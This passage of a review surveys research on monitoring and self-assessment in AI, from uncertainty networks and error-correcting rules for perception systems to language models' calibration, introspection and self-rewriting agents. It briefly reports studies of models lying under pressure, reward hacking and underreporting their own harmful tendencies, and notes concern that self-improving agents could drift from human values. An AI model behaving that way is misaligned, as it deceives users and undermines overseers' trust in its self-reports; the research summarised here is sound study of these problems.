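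The buyer of a finished network can't retrain it this way. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) instead attaches a small second network to the finished one and leaves the original's answers unchanged. The second network takes as input the activity of several of the original's internal layers and, like the evidential network, returns a distribution that shows how firmly the class probabilities are supported. Training it requires the original's labelled training data but no new examples.

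In one demonstration, the original network had learned to read digits and then received pictures of clothes. The added network gave much sharper distributions for digits than for clothes, and it separated the two better when it read two layers instead of one. Shen and colleagues add noise to some of the validation images and stop training the added network when it best distinguishes noisy images from clean ones. The noise stands in for all unfamiliar input, but a new environment may be unfamiliar in other ways.

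### Predicting another network's failures

A second network can also learn to predict directly whether the first one is right. Antoine Pasquali, Bert Timmermans and Axel Cleeremans used this approach in *Know thyself* (2010) to model human awareness. In some psychology experiments, people bet on their own answers, and researchers take good betting as a sign that people are aware of what they know. In the paper's three simulations, neural networks learned to place high or low bets on their own responses, and their betting resembled people's.

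Roboticists adopted the idea for safety. In *Introspective perception* (2016), Shreyansh Daftry and colleagues trained a model to predict from a small drone's camera images when its vision system would fail. Xi, Scaria and colleagues object in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) that such monitors predict failures without explaining or correcting them. According to Rao and Advani, more recent monitors check for failures in a vehicle's predictions of how other road users will move and in the maps it makes as it drives.

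One current failure predictor is the learned monitor that Leiva and colleagues tested on six aerial-image detectors. Each detection comes with 1,024 numbers from inside the detector. For each of four classes, the method groups the detector's training examples into three clusters and records their centres. It then measures how far a new detection lies from each of the 12 centres. A conventional classifier, trained on detections marked right or wrong, turns these distances into a probability of error. A supposed pedestrian that lies far from every pedestrian centre, or close to a vehicle centre, is suspect.

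For every 100 errors, the monitor caught 19 and also flagged about 7 correct detections, so 74% of its alarms were correct. It caught 25% of the errors made by the detector trained in clear weather, with 88% of alarms correct, but 13% of those made by the detector trained in snow, with 61% of alarms correct.

The monitor may have missed so many errors partly because it learned from detections on the detector's own training images. A detector usually makes fewer mistakes on those images than on new ones, and possibly different mistakes. Training the monitor on separate labelled images would avoid this, but Shen and colleagues warn that monitors trained to predict correctness can be unreliable when the separate sample is small.

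### Rules learned from labelled mistakes

Xi and colleagues use labelled mistakes to learn rules that a person can read. They developed the method for programs that infer from GPS tracks whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. The designer lists conditions that might indicate an error, and the learning algorithm selects those that do. Wei and colleagues include these "error detection and correction rules" in their framework for metacognitive AI as a way for a system to adapt by erasing or changing a model's outputs.

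Suppose a classifier labels road users and someone has checked a sample that contains 250 motorcycles. The classifier calls 200 objects motorcycles, and 150 of them are. Its precision, the share of its motorcycle labels that are right, is $150/200 = 0.75$. Its recall, the share of motorcycles it finds, is $150/250 = 0.60$. The designer proposes three conditions:

| Condition | Wrong motorcycle labels it covers | Right motorcycle labels it covers |
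|---|---|---|
| The object is in a cycle lane | 40 | 10 |
| The object is unusually small | 25 | 8 |
| The image is dark | 30 | 45 |

The designer also limits the loss of recall, here to 0.05, so the rule may erase at most 12 correct labels from the 250 motorcycles. This excludes the darkness condition. Of the remaining two, the algorithm picks the cycle lane condition because it covers more errors. It then considers adding the size condition, but the two together would erase 15 correct labels, even with objects that meet both conditions counted only once. This exceeds the limit, so the finished rule erases the label "motorcycle" from any object in a cycle lane. This leaves 150 labels, of which 140 are right, so precision rises to 0.93 and recall falls to 0.56.

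Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, prove how much such a rule changes both figures. Let $P$ and $R$ be the original precision and recall, $s$ the share of motorcycle labels that the rule flags, and $q$ the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Then

$$\text{gain in precision} = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl(q-(1-P)\bigr), \qquad \text{loss of recall} = (1-q)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}.$$

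In the example, $s = 50/200 = 0.25$ and $q = 40/50 = 0.8$. Precision rises by $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.8 - 0.25) = 0.18$ and recall falls by $0.2 \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.04$, which matches the counts.

Precision thus improves exactly when the flagged labels are wrong more often than the classifier's motorcycle labels in general. Even the darkness condition would improve precision, because 40% of the labels it covers are wrong, compared with 25% overall. But it would cut recall from 0.60 to 0.42, and erasing labels can never raise recall. Neither formula assumes that errors are independent, which is an advantage over MetaGen and MetaCOG. However, $q$ and $s$ have to come from labelled data, and the formulas describe only the conditions in which those values were measured.

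### Why replacing a label is harder

A correcting rule replaces the erased label with another. Suppose the 50 flagged objects are 30 bicycles, 10 motorcycles and 10 electric scooters, and the classifier has also labelled 100 other objects as bicycles, 80 of them correctly. Calling all the flagged objects bicycles would lower that label's precision from 0.80 to $110/150$, or 0.73, because only 60% of them are bicycles. Shakarian and colleagues prove that a replacement can't raise the new label's precision if the share of flagged objects that belong to the new class is lower than the label's current precision.

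Xi and colleagues' learning algorithm would reject this rule for the same reason, even though the replacement would make 30 of the 50 labels right instead of 10. Protecting the precision of each class can therefore mean rejecting a change that would make the system more accurate overall.

This may help explain a puzzling result in Xi and colleagues' own tests on three neural networks:

| Network | Errors caught | Alarms that were correct | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
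|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98.2% | 98.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 78.0% | 99.6% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| The same with attention | 94.1% | 99.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

The rules caught nearly all the convolutional network's errors but didn't improve its accuracy. If 98.7% of the flagged labels were wrong, replacing them with labels that were right more than 1.3% of the time would have raised accuracy. Shakarian and colleagues argue that correction fails when a model can't distinguish the flagged cases, because its next prediction is less likely to be right than its first. That explains why any gain would be small, but not why accuracy didn't improve.

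The other difficulty with the method is finding good conditions. Xi and colleagues used a speed limit taken from the training data and a set of extra classifiers, each trained to recognise one mode of travel. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (2024) avoids the need for specialist knowledge by using the model's own labels at another level of detail. In an example from Shakarian and colleagues, a model labels a car both "Toyota" and "American make". An algorithm can learn from labelled data that "Toyota" is usually wrong when the two appear together. The rule also provides a constraint, that no car is both, which researchers have used to retrain the model. The learned monitor then guides training, as MetaCOG did when its conclusions became training labels.

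### Combining the rules of several models

Erasing labels lowers recall, but another model may have labelled the same object correctly. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) use such labels to recover some of the recall that the rules lose. They trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, one in clear weather and the others in rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They tested them on 15 sets of images with mixtures of weather that were not in any detector's training data.

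Each detector has its own error rules, learned from its own training data. After the rules have erased suspicious labels, an optimisation program selects which detectors' labels to accept for each class. It might accept the fog detector's vehicle labels but not its pedestrian labels. The program keeps as many labels as possible while limiting how often an object has two conflicting ones. If an object still has more than one label, the label from the most confident detector is used.

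Leiva and colleagues measure success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Averaged over the 15 sets, the method scored 0.47, the best single detector 0.42 and a majority vote 0.20. They report an average relative gain over the best single detector of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. All the scores were low in the worst weather, with 0.21 for the method and 0.18 for the best detector. The best detector is a demanding standard, because identifying it in a new environment would require labels.

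Two features of the test favoured the method. The researchers used the true positions of objects to match detections of the same object, information that nobody would have in a new environment. They also seem to have chosen the limit on conflicting labels using results on the test sets.

The gain over voting disappeared in the later study by Leiva and colleagues, which used newer detectors. The optimisation method averaged 0.63, and a vote among the detectors that had reported the object averaged 0.64. On real drone images, with one detector for colour photographs and one for infrared, both methods scored 0.67, just below the infrared detector alone at 0.68.

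The optimisation method did better than voting when the detectors' errors were not independent. Leiva and colleagues simulated an attacker who picks three of the six detectors and makes them give an object the same wrong label. With 90% of the objects attacked, the optimisation method averaged 0.42 and voting 0.35. Voting treats three matching labels as strong evidence, whereas the optimisation method can disregard a detector's labels for a whole class. The study did not report attack results without the error rules, so it's unclear how much the learned monitors contributed.

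### Hand-written checks on a running system

Engineers can also catch errors by comparing sensors that should agree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) did this in a driving simulator with Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving system. Apollo detects obstacles separately by camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), then combines the results into a fourth output. The researchers wrote three tests for each pair of outputs, 18 in total. The first test fails if the two outputs contain different numbers of obstacles in the area both cover, the second if matching obstacles are more than 2.5 metres apart, and the third if matching obstacles have different labels.

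A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which output is at fault. Antonante and colleagues compared several ways of finding the fault. One treats everything that a failed test covers as faulty. Another attributes the fault to whichever source the designer considers less reliable. A third looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failed tests. The most elaborate method learns from labelled simulations how often each test detects a real fault and how often it gives a false alarm, then finds the most likely faults.

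| Method | Correct about which faults are present | Correct about whether there is any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything the test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Learned test reliability | 93.3% | 76.7% |

The monitor trained on labels identified faults best, but it beat the designer's ranking of the sensors by less than one percentage point. It was worse at the simpler task of noticing that something was wrong, because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. That can be reasonable. For example, if each sensor is faulty 5% of the time, and a test of camera against lidar has a 90% chance of detecting a fault in either and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, about half of the test's failures would be false alarms. But for a car about to hit something, an unnecessary alarm may be much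 less harmful than a missed fault.

Antonante and colleagues also prove when the faults can be identified with certainty. They call a system $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly as long as there are no more than $\kappa$ of them. For their version of Apollo, $\kappa$ depends on how reliable the tests are:

- If a test always fails when any fault it covers is present, $\kappa$ is 5.
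- If a test may pass when all the faults it covers are present, for instance because two sensors make the same mistake, $\kappa$ is 3.
- If a test may pass whenever there is a fault, $\kappa$ is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

The tests they wrote belong in the last category. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a bin that isn't there, the number of obstacles is still correct and the counting test can pass. Antonante and colleagues made the same weak assumption in their experiments with the smallest set of faults. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but these tests don't meet its conditions.

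They also give a statistical guarantee that holds for any method of identifying faults, including learned ones. If a method makes $\hat h$ mistakes per case on average in $n$ labelled test cases, and there are $N$ possible faults, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true average is at most

$$\hat h + N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Apollo had 16 possible faults, and the learned method averaged 1.1 mistakes per case over 165 test cases. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the expected number of mistakes is $1.1 + 1.7 = 2.8$ per case. This bound assumes that the test cases are independent and that future cases come from the same distribution. The first assumption is doubtful, because the researchers recorded a case every 0.3 seconds and neighbouring cases would be very similar. The second fails whenever the car enters conditions unlike those in the simulations.

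### What has to stay the same in a new environment

Labels from the old environment are useful only if something about the errors carries over to the new one. What this is depends on the method:

| Method | What it needs from the monitored system | What it returns | What must still hold in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Confidence scores | A corrected probability | A given score is right as often as before |
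| Evidential network (Sensoy and colleagues) | Training from scratch | Class probabilities and an uncertainty | Unfamiliar images produce little evidence |
| Added network (Shen and colleagues) | Internal activity | Class probabilities and an uncertainty | Unfamiliar images look different to the internal layers |
| Failure predictor (Leiva and colleagues) | Internal features | A probability of error | Errors have similar features to earlier errors |
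| Learned rules (Xi and colleagues) | Labels, and any other outputs the conditions use | A warning and sometimes a new label | Flagged labels are wrong more often than the rest |
| Consistency tests (Antonante and colleagues) | Outputs of several sensors | A list of likely faults | The sensors don't all make the same mistake |

Learned rules have some experimental support here. Xi and colleagues removed walking and driving from the training data and tested the networks on all five modes of travel. Rules learned from the same reduced data improved accuracy by between 6.4% and 8.5%, even though they could not assign either missing mode. Adding 20% of the examples of the missing modes to the data for learning the rules raised accuracy to 0.65 for all three networks, an improvement of 17% to 18%. The networks stayed the same, so this could also work for someone who can't retrain a closed system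 but can label a few examples.

Shakarian and colleagues call a condition "distribution invariant" if it continues to pick out the less accurate labels in every environment of interest. Logical contradictions don't always qualify, though they suggest that these clearly do. A car labelled both "Toyota" and "American make" must have at least one wrong label, but it need not be "Toyota". Suppose that in a new country the model still recognises Toyotas but often gets the make's nationality wrong. Of its 100 "Toyota" labels, 80 are right, and 40 of the 100 cars are also labelled "American make". If 36 of those 40 really are Toyotas, a rule that erases "Toyota" whenever both labels appear will remove 36 correct labels and 4 wrong ones, lowering precision from 0.80 to $44/60$, or 0.73.

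A comparison between sensors does not depend on earlier examples in this way. Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor on a deer crossing the road, a scenario that was not in its training data. The camera missed the deer, but the radar detected it, and the test comparing the sensors failed 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten further runs in different light and weather, the monitor gave no false alarms and warned of the collision an average of 7.5 seconds ahead.

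The scenario also shows where the approach fails. For a few metres the deer was outside the radar's field of view, and both the camera and the lidar missed it. The outputs agreed, so the alarm stopped while the deer was still in the road. A trained monitor might have caught this, but only if someone had thought to include labelled images of deer in its training data.

MetaCOG does not rely on old labels because it can estimate error rates in the new environment. Unlike monitors trained on labelled errors, however, it needs the errors to be sufficiently independent.

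### Who checks the monitor

Adding a second monitor to check the first would leave the second one unchecked. In Rao and Advani's system, a program keeps the language model's changes within limits and takes no action if a proposal is still invalid after one retry. The program does not judge whether the language model's diagnosis is right or whether the change will help, so it limits the damage a bad monitor can do but does not reveal that the monitor is bad.

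Antonante and colleagues' learned method includes a record of the monitor's own reliability, since it estimates how often each test misses a fault or gives a false alarm. Those estimates come from a simulator that supplies the correct answers. On a real road, nobody would know whether fog had made a test less reliable without comparing its results with the correct answers.

Checking a learned rule takes few labels if the rule works well. In the motorcycle example, a person could inspect ten flagged labels from the new environment, and about eight should be wrong. If the rule had stopped working and flagged labels were wrong only 25% of the time, like motorcycle labels in general, the chance of finding seven or more wrong would be about 0.4%. But the person would also have to inspect some unflagged labels, because the classifier itself may have become less accurate. If 60% of all its motorcycle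 labels are now wrong, ten labels flagged by a useless rule would still include seven or more wrong ones 38% of the time.

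## Added monitors and learned self-assessment in language models

An object detector can't answer questions about itself, so anyone who wants to know how it errs has to study its outputs. Users can ask a language model how sure it is of an answer, or what it would do in some situation, but it is hard to know where the reply comes from. The reply might draw on the model's internal states, which its text alone doesn't reveal. But the model's training text includes a great deal about language models, so it could also produce a plausible self-description from what people have written about such systems in general.

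Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. For example, people know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns the idea into a test. A model with privileged access should describe its own state better than another model could with the same outside information.

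One test of self-assessment used temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model wrote a sentence and guessed its own temperature, and other models guessed it from the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. They seem to judge by the sentence's style. A model asked for a "crazy" sentence usually reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, and anyone who read the sentence could make the same guess.

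If a model has no privileged access to its own internal states, its account of itself is no more reliable than another model's account of it. The user of such a model is in much the same position as the buyer of a closed detector.

### A hand-built loop around a language model

Designers can avoid relying on a model's self-knowledge by building a monitor around it. *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes such a monitor for SAMI, a program that has served over 11,000 users and introduces students on an online master's course at Georgia Tech to classmates with similar interests. At the object level, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini extracts hobbies, locations and academic interests from a student's introductory post. SAMI stores these details, finds students who share some of them, and uses the language model to write a recommendation.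 The model sometimes invents, omits or misunderstands details, for example by taking a student's former home for the current one.

The meta level starts work when a student complains. Suppose that SAMI has recorded a student as living in Seoul, a city the post mentioned for another reason:

1. The program recognises the student's message as a request for a correction and extracts the relevant details.
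2. It compares the message with written descriptions of its own tasks and picks the most similar, here the extraction of details from posts. If nothing is similar enough, it stops.
3. It retrieves the student's stored data and original post. The language model then classifies the problem as an invention, an omission, a misinterpretation or a change in the student's circumstances.
4. It looks up the repair for that task in a library written by the designers, and replaces Seoul with Atlanta.
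5. The language model writes the student a step-by-step explanation.

The task descriptions are a metarepresentation because they describe the program itself. But the designers wrote them, and they don't record how often each task goes wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on 20 cases based on real student data, most with a deliberately inserted error. It identified the right task and type of problem in 15 cases, repaired the data in 18, and gave a correct and complete explanation in all 20. The wrong diagnoses came mainly from terse feedback such as "It's ML for Trading". With more detailed messages, the loop succeeded in all 20 cases.

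These are good results for a small, old model, but Kim and colleagues did not compare the loop with giving the model the complaint and the stored data and asking for a correction. The loop also relies on the student to notice errors and, like Meta-AQUA, on a library of anticipated failures, which the designers based on 32 issues reported in earlier semesters.

Other hand-built loops have the model look for its own errors. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) prompted small versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, with about eight billion parameters, through a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluating. Successful self-corrections tripled. In blind comparisons of 580 pairs of answers, people preferred the results for trustworthiness and self-awareness 84% of the time, though an answer can sound self-aware without being accurate. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues,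 2026) cites a study by Advani that found such prompts could harm reasoning models below about seven to nine billion parameters, because the models introduced new errors while correcting old ones.

A separate checking step can help even if the same model does the checking. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models explicitly rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from outside than when the identical claim was in their own reasoning. Telling a model to distrust itself did not have this effect if the claim stayed in its reasoning. The models often worked out the right answer anyway, without ever rejecting the wrong claim. Part of the benefit of an added monitor may therefore come just from moving the claim out of the model's reasoning, which requires no knowledge of the model's typical mistakes.

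### The case for agents that learn their own metacognition

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that agents need more than hand-built metacognitive loops to keep improving. An agent here is a program that uses a language model to act, and a self-improving agent also learns from its attempts. Its metacognition is "extrinsic" if a mechanism designed by people decides what it learns, how it learns and how to measure its progress, and "intrinsic" if the agent makes those decisions itself, using what it knows about its own abilities.

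They expect extrinsic loops to fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows the loop. A loop that retrains a model on its own correct solutions works for mathematics problems with known answers, but it may be useless for learning fine motor skills. An agent can outgrow a loop that relies on its judgement if, for example, it gets better at solving problems faster than it gets better at judging its solutions. The loop then gradually stops helping.

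Liu and van der Schaar draw their evidence from three systems. STaR retrains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, using a procedure determined entirely by people. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, tracks its skills and chooses what to learn next, but its learning method is fixed. The characters in Generative Agents, a simulation of everyday life, reflect on their experiences and change their plans. Liu and van der Schaar think that systems with more intrinsic metacognition make more sustained progress. But the three systems do different things, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of metacognition. Voyager's advantage over a curriculum designed by experts is better evidence. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs rigorous testing. They also don't want to leave everything to the agent, which could get stuck in unproductive learning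 or drift away from human values. They suggest, for instance, that people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Hyperagents*. They started with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own code. A fixed mechanism, designed for coding tasks, analyzes the agent's past results and generates instructions for what to improve. In the new system, a meta agent rewrites the code of the agent that does the task and can also rewrite its own code. The system keeps an archive of versions, picks a promising one, has it produce a modified copy, scores the copy and repeats the process.

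The researchers ran each method five times on two tasks. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to design the rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on new test tasks.

| Meta level | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, written for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
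| The new system's first meta agent, kept fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Able to rewrite itself | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gap between 0.710 and 0.0 exaggerates the benefit of self-modification. The initial program scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right format. The hand-adapted version is a fairer comparison, and the self-modifying system did not beat it by a statistically significant margin. On coding, the fixed mechanism reached 0.307 and the self-modifying system 0.267, although the fixed one started from a higher score. The results support the claim that fixed loops transfer badly to new tasks, but they don't show that a learned loop does better than one that people have designed for the task.

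The best evidence for Liu and van der Schaar comes from a further experiment, in which Zhang and colleagues took programs that had developed on the paper and robot tasks, froze their meta agents, and had these build graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 attempts the transferred meta agents produced much better graders, while the original meta agent and those from the hand-adapted system made little or no progress. The transferred meta agents accounted for nearly all of this benefit, having acquired generally useful tools such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance. However, the researchers kept the underlying language model and the scoring fixed, and the system learned from scores based on real decisions and simulator results, whereas MetaCOG has no such scores.

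### Why experience may not be enough

Johnson and colleagues also consider metacognition the weak point of current AI, but they are less confident that a system will acquire it from experience. They start from problems with no computable best answer, for which people rely on rules of thumb. These rules often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Metacognition is needed to find missing information, choose between strategies and check that the result makes sense. In one example, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

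Language models have some of the abilities that metacognition requires. They can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step was in the right direction. But Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that the models struggle to understand their own goals and capabilities and the strength of their evidence. Ordinary training may not correct this because it rewards a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning how to reach them. Johnson and colleagues suspect that human metacognition is mainly a product of evolution and that people learn particular strategies from experience.

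One of their proposals would train metacognition by rewarding a model only when it chooses both the right strategy and the right answer. Another would engineer it by adding checkpoints that pause the system when its confidence falls below a threshold. Their argument therefore supports a mixture of training and engineering, but it rests mostly on an analogy with people, and Zhang and colleagues' transfer experiment suggests that a program can learn at least some general methods of improvement from experience.

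### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

An added monitor would be less necessary if a model could reliably state how likely it is to be right. To be reliable, its stated confidence must match how often it is right, which is called calibration, and must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first states 70% confidence every time. The second states 90% for 70 answers, of which 63 are right, and 23% for the other 30, of which 7 are right. Both are well calibrated, but only the second model's confidence helps to find the mistakes. If a person checks every answer with a confidence below 50%, they will find 23 of the second model's 30 errors and none of the first's.

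Psychologists measure this second quality with the ratio

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

where $d'$ measures how well someone does the task and meta-$d'$ how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost.

Liu and colleagues report that Dai applied this measure to leading models, including GPT-5.2. On a scale from 0 to 100, more than 75% of the models' stated confidence scores fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave better results. The ratios for stated confidence ranged from about 0.62 to 0.92. Wang and others calculated confidence from the probabilities that models with under nine billion parameters assigned to their words, and found ratios between 0.85 and 1.05. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough,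 but it suggests that a model's internal probabilities contain information that its stated confidence omits. A monitor with access to those probabilities may therefore have an advantage over one that relies on stated confidence.

The survey also describes tests of whether models learn about themselves from experience. Cash and others found that models were largely overconfident on several tasks and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence afterwards based on how they had done. Barkan and others found that leading models predicted their own success better than chance, but their predictions did not improve as they became familiar with a task. By contrast, MetaCOG's estimates of a detector's error rates became much more accurate as it processed more scenes.

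Liu and colleagues found that telling a model in its prompt that it was good at metacognition moderately improved the match between its stated confidence and its internal uncertainty. Rewarding accurate self-assessment during training improved it strongly. This favours learning over a fixed instruction, though a model's stated confidence can match its internal confidence even when its answer is wrong.

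### Whether a model can predict its own behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know how they tend to behave. They used nine sets of tests, covering behaviors such as bias, lying under pressure and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). One set measured, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and the model had to predict these rates. The study covered nine models from six companies and ran three of them, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without extended reasoning.

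The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Information provided | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
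| The model's record in other situations | Another model, acting as an analyst | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. Its answers correlated only slightly better with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25). The three most advanced models were not significantly better than the smaller ones at describing themselves. Models also predicted harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general.

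In some of these tests, all the models behaved alike, so each had little to know about itself in particular. In others, such as following a company's rules over a long task, almost all the measurable variation was specific to each model, and self-prediction was still poor. But the models saw only the opening of those tasks, which may have been too little for anyone to predict the outcome. The models' self-predictions also contained a little information that the average behaviour of the other models did not. The results therefore show that self-knowledge contributes very little to these predictions, though they don't rule it out.

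Claude Sonnet 4, the analyst, used the models' records to predict their behaviour better than the models did from the same records. This favours a separate monitor that learns from what a model has done, much as MetaCOG learns from a detector's reports. However, the records contained measured behaviour, so someone had to test the models first.

Another option is to train a model on a record of its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that this improved the model's predictions of the behaviour covered in training but also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before. The improvement did not transfer broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

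Other experiments have trained one model to predict itself and a second, on the same data, to predict the first. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, asking how changes to a prompt would affect the answer. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found the opposite for questions about internal processes, such as which inputs activate a given feature of the network. A model trained to explain its own features did better than even more capable models trained to explain the same features. Models also explained a target better the more similar they were to it, so the advantage may come from shared internal representations rather than from a model observing its own processes.

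### Whether a model can report its internal states

A model can't infer a state from its own text if researchers change the state without changing the text. To do this, they add a pattern of activity to the network, such as one that represents a particular concept. They then ask the model whether it notices anything. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts four criteria from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) for counting the answer as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through the model's earlier text. The report must also come from a representation of the state itself, not from a direct translation of the state into words. This last criterion is the hardest to test, and it resembles Fleming and colleagues'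 distinction between a confidence report and metarepresentation.

Models sometimes pass such tests. But *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) summarises a study by Lederman and Mahowald in which models could detect that something had disturbed their activity but couldn't reliably identify what it was. A monitor with this ability could flag a problem without being able to diagnose it reliably.

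*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a more striking failure. The researchers induced an internal state associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and which they could still detect at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Yet when they simply asked, in various ways, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study were similarly unaware that position had influenced their choice of stockings. A monitor that reads the network's activity directly could have detected the state.

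### One word for many abilities

These experiments concern a program that corrects student records, a program that rewrites its own code, confidence scores, predictions of behaviour and reports of injected states, all of which researchers describe as metacognition or closely related to it. One objection is that the word is too loose for the results to settle anything, and some of the field's advocates partly agree. Liu and colleagues find no consensus on its meaning for language models, and note that many papers use it for ordinary revision of an answer, which only loosely matches its use in psychology. One group they cite defines "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Ji and colleagues call the term "conceptually and analytically unstable" when researchers apply it across such different work, though they believe that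 all of this work addresses the single problem of how a system governs its own activity.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) include metacognition among ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have, but find large gaps in the benchmarks for it. Their definition combines self-knowledge, monitoring and control, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. The pain experiment, for example, does not test whether a model can decide when to search for more evidence.

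The objection is a good reason not to treat SAMI's repairs as evidence that language models know themselves, or poor self-prediction as evidence that hand-built loops work. It applies less to comparisons in which the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues' hand-adapted and self-modifying systems were tested on the same papers and robots, and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same records as the models it was predicting. Those results don't depend on whether any of this is called "metacognition".
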